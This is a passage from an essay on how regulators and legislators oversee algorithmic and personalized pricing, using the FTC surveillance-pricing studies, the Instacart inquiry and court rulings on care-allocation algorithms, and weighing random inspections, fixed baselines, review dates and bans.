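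The documents described tools that could record how far down a page a shopper scrolled, or use the mouse to detect that someone was about to leave. A shopper could never have learned about these tools by comparing receipts.

But the study included little about what anyone paid. Its examples were hypothetical, such as a shop that shows more expensive baby thermometers to a customer it has identified as a new parent. Some of the companies denied that their tools set individual prices. The study found that the tools existed, but staff had not yet established how they affected prices or whether they did harm.

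The FTC announced that its commissioners had voted 3–2 to publish these early results. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the majority was rushing them out days before a change of president. He warned that companies might cooperate less if they feared the agency would release damaging material before hearing them out. His criticism of the evidence was fair. But the new administration shelved the study, according to Groundwork Collaborative, and without the early release the public might have learned nothing from it for years.

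Ferguson, by then chairman, returned to the subject 21 months later. The FTC (2026) sent its new orders to companies that sell to the public, whereas the earlier study had covered only their suppliers. The companies have 45 days to reply, so their answers are due in mid-December 2026. James notes that the agency has given no date for publishing its findings.

The FTC's powers did not change between 2024 and 2026, but its leaders decided when to use them. Custom also affects which practices the agency examines. In 2024 Ferguson called pricing by personal data "ancient and commonplace" in some industries (Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Announces Inquiry Into Surveillance Pricing*). Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Regarding 'Personalized Pricing'* (2026) attributes the FTC's 2026 draft policy to concern that the practice was spreading to markets that had not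 used it before. An agency that looks for departures from custom will tend to miss practices that were already customary when it began looking.

Courts can hold a new system to a much older rule. Judges in Arkansas and Idaho found that algorithms for allocating care broke laws on fair procedure that were not written with algorithms in mind. The number of other states using similar software didn't affect those rulings. In Idaho, a settlement then guaranteed that people whose budgets the algorithm had cut would keep their original budgets.

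Such cases are slow and expensive. The lawyers in Idaho spent more than 2,000 hours and $40,000 on experts, and every system in the study that a court or agency stopped took years to stop. The remedy may also reach only those who sued. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people, while hundreds of others with similar cuts got nothing. After most of the abandonments in the study, owners did not review the decisions their systems had already made. In a rare exception, after students in Britain protested against exam grades set by an algorithm, exam boards withdrew all the grades and used teachers' assessments instead.

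By requiring disclosure, legislators can let officials question companies before anyone has proved harm. New York requires companies to disclose when they use personal data to set prices. The state held off enforcing the law until a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by the National Retail Federation, a trade group, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York*. In January 2026 the attorney general used the law to demand Instacart's agreements with retailers and an explanation of how it chose shoppers for its experiments. Instacart told Reuters that it complied fully (Godoy, 2026), but the attorney general thought its notices were too hard to find because customers had to click on small print to reach them.

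The same industry can also stop a bill before it becomes law. In 2025 the sponsors of a Colorado bill against personalized prices and wages asked a committee not to advance it after companies objected. California's senators narrowed a similar bill to grocery stores, and its sponsor then postponed it for a year. Several states and cities did pass bans in 2026. Legislators still mostly depend on others to learn what companies are doing. The House Oversight Committee (2026), for example, asked the FTC for a briefing that September while running its own inquiry.

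### Random inspections and fixed measurements

An agency can give itself a reason to look by randomly selecting employers to inspect. If 5% of employers are breaking a rule, it needs to check 60 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one violator (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). If only 1% are, it needs to check about 300.

That assumes inspectors recognise every violation. If they miss nine out of ten, the chance of finding any in 60 inspections drops to 26%. New York's reviewers missed most of the possible violations that the Comptroller's auditors found, so a random sample alone would not have helped the city much. Inspectors also need a good checklist. Random inspections also burden law-abiding firms.

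The work needed to check prices depends heavily on the investigator's legal powers. The Instacart investigators used more than 400 hours of volunteers' time to cover five stores, and had to discard over half of the submissions. A regulator able to demand the company's price logs could check thousands of stores with less work.

Random checks reveal how many firms break a rule today, but inspectors may still relax their idea of what counts as a violation. To catch that, an agency could measure the same thing every year and compare each result with the first one, not the previous year's. Suppose the average gap between the lowest and highest price for an item was 13% at the start and rose by two points a year. No single year's rise would look alarming, yet after five years the gap would be 23%.

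The same idea works for judgment. An agency could mix a few old cases, unmarked, into those its reviewers assess each year. If reviewers began to pass cases their predecessors had rejected, the agency would know its standard had moved. Levari and colleagues' experiments suggest that telling reviewers to be consistent would probably not be enough. The agency would still have to decide whether the old verdict or the new one was right.

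Instacart illustrates two ways that measurements of this kind go wrong. The company had offered its tests since 2023, so a baseline taken in September 2025 would have included two years of experiments. And when Instacart stopped testing item prices, it still let retailers and brands test discounts and promotions. An inspector who recorded only item prices might report that the differences had disappeared, when some had moved into the discounts. Someone needs to check periodically that a fixed measure still covers the practice.

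### Review dates and prohibitions

A review date makes legislators or officials look at a rule again, even if nobody is complaining. The FTC did something a little similar when it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years because of the risk to customers. By the time such a ban ends, many other shops may be using the technology, and the company can argue that it only wants to do the same. The review will be more useful if the agency compares the technology's errors at that point with those that led to the ban.

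The default when nobody acts also matters. Companies benefit from delay when a prohibition expires unless legislators renew it. A law can instead make permission to use a system expire unless the company produces evidence that it still works as promised. New York's hiring law does this on a small scale, because an employer may not use a tool whose last bias audit is more than a year old. Every employer that uses such a tool therefore has to keep paying for audits, and there is a risk that the audits become routine paperwork that nobody reads.

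Prohibitions depend least on public vigilance, because officials need only show that a company did the forbidden thing. But all the bans in the cases Johnson and colleagues studied applied to using a technology, not to developing it. A company can therefore keep improving a banned system and wait for the law to change, or sell it somewhere else. Rules also impose costs on companies that have done nothing wrong. According to *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026), a law firm's summary, Ferguson told senators that an earlier proposal for rules on algorithmic pricing would have had "staggering" compliance costs.

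A ban on personalized pricing would also take lower prices away from some customers to protect the rest. Legislators might reasonably accept this trade-off, but they should do so knowingly.

The greater danger in fixing a standard is that the original objection may be wrong. If Congress had banned credit scoring in the 1950s, when many credit managers distrusted it, the law would have protected borrowers from being reduced to a number. It would also have preserved the personal judgment that scoring later replaced, including its prejudices, and borrowers who would have done better under a formula might never have known that they were worse off.

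Legislators can lower this risk by writing down why they object. Suppose a city bans grocery prices tailored to each shopper because it believes they raise bills for people with few shops nearby. After five years it could check this belief against sales records from places without a ban. If bills there had not risen, the city would have a reason to lift the ban other than people having got used to the practice. If instead it had objected that a shop should not charge two people differently for the same box of cereal, sales records could not settle the matter, and the council would have to argue about fairness again.
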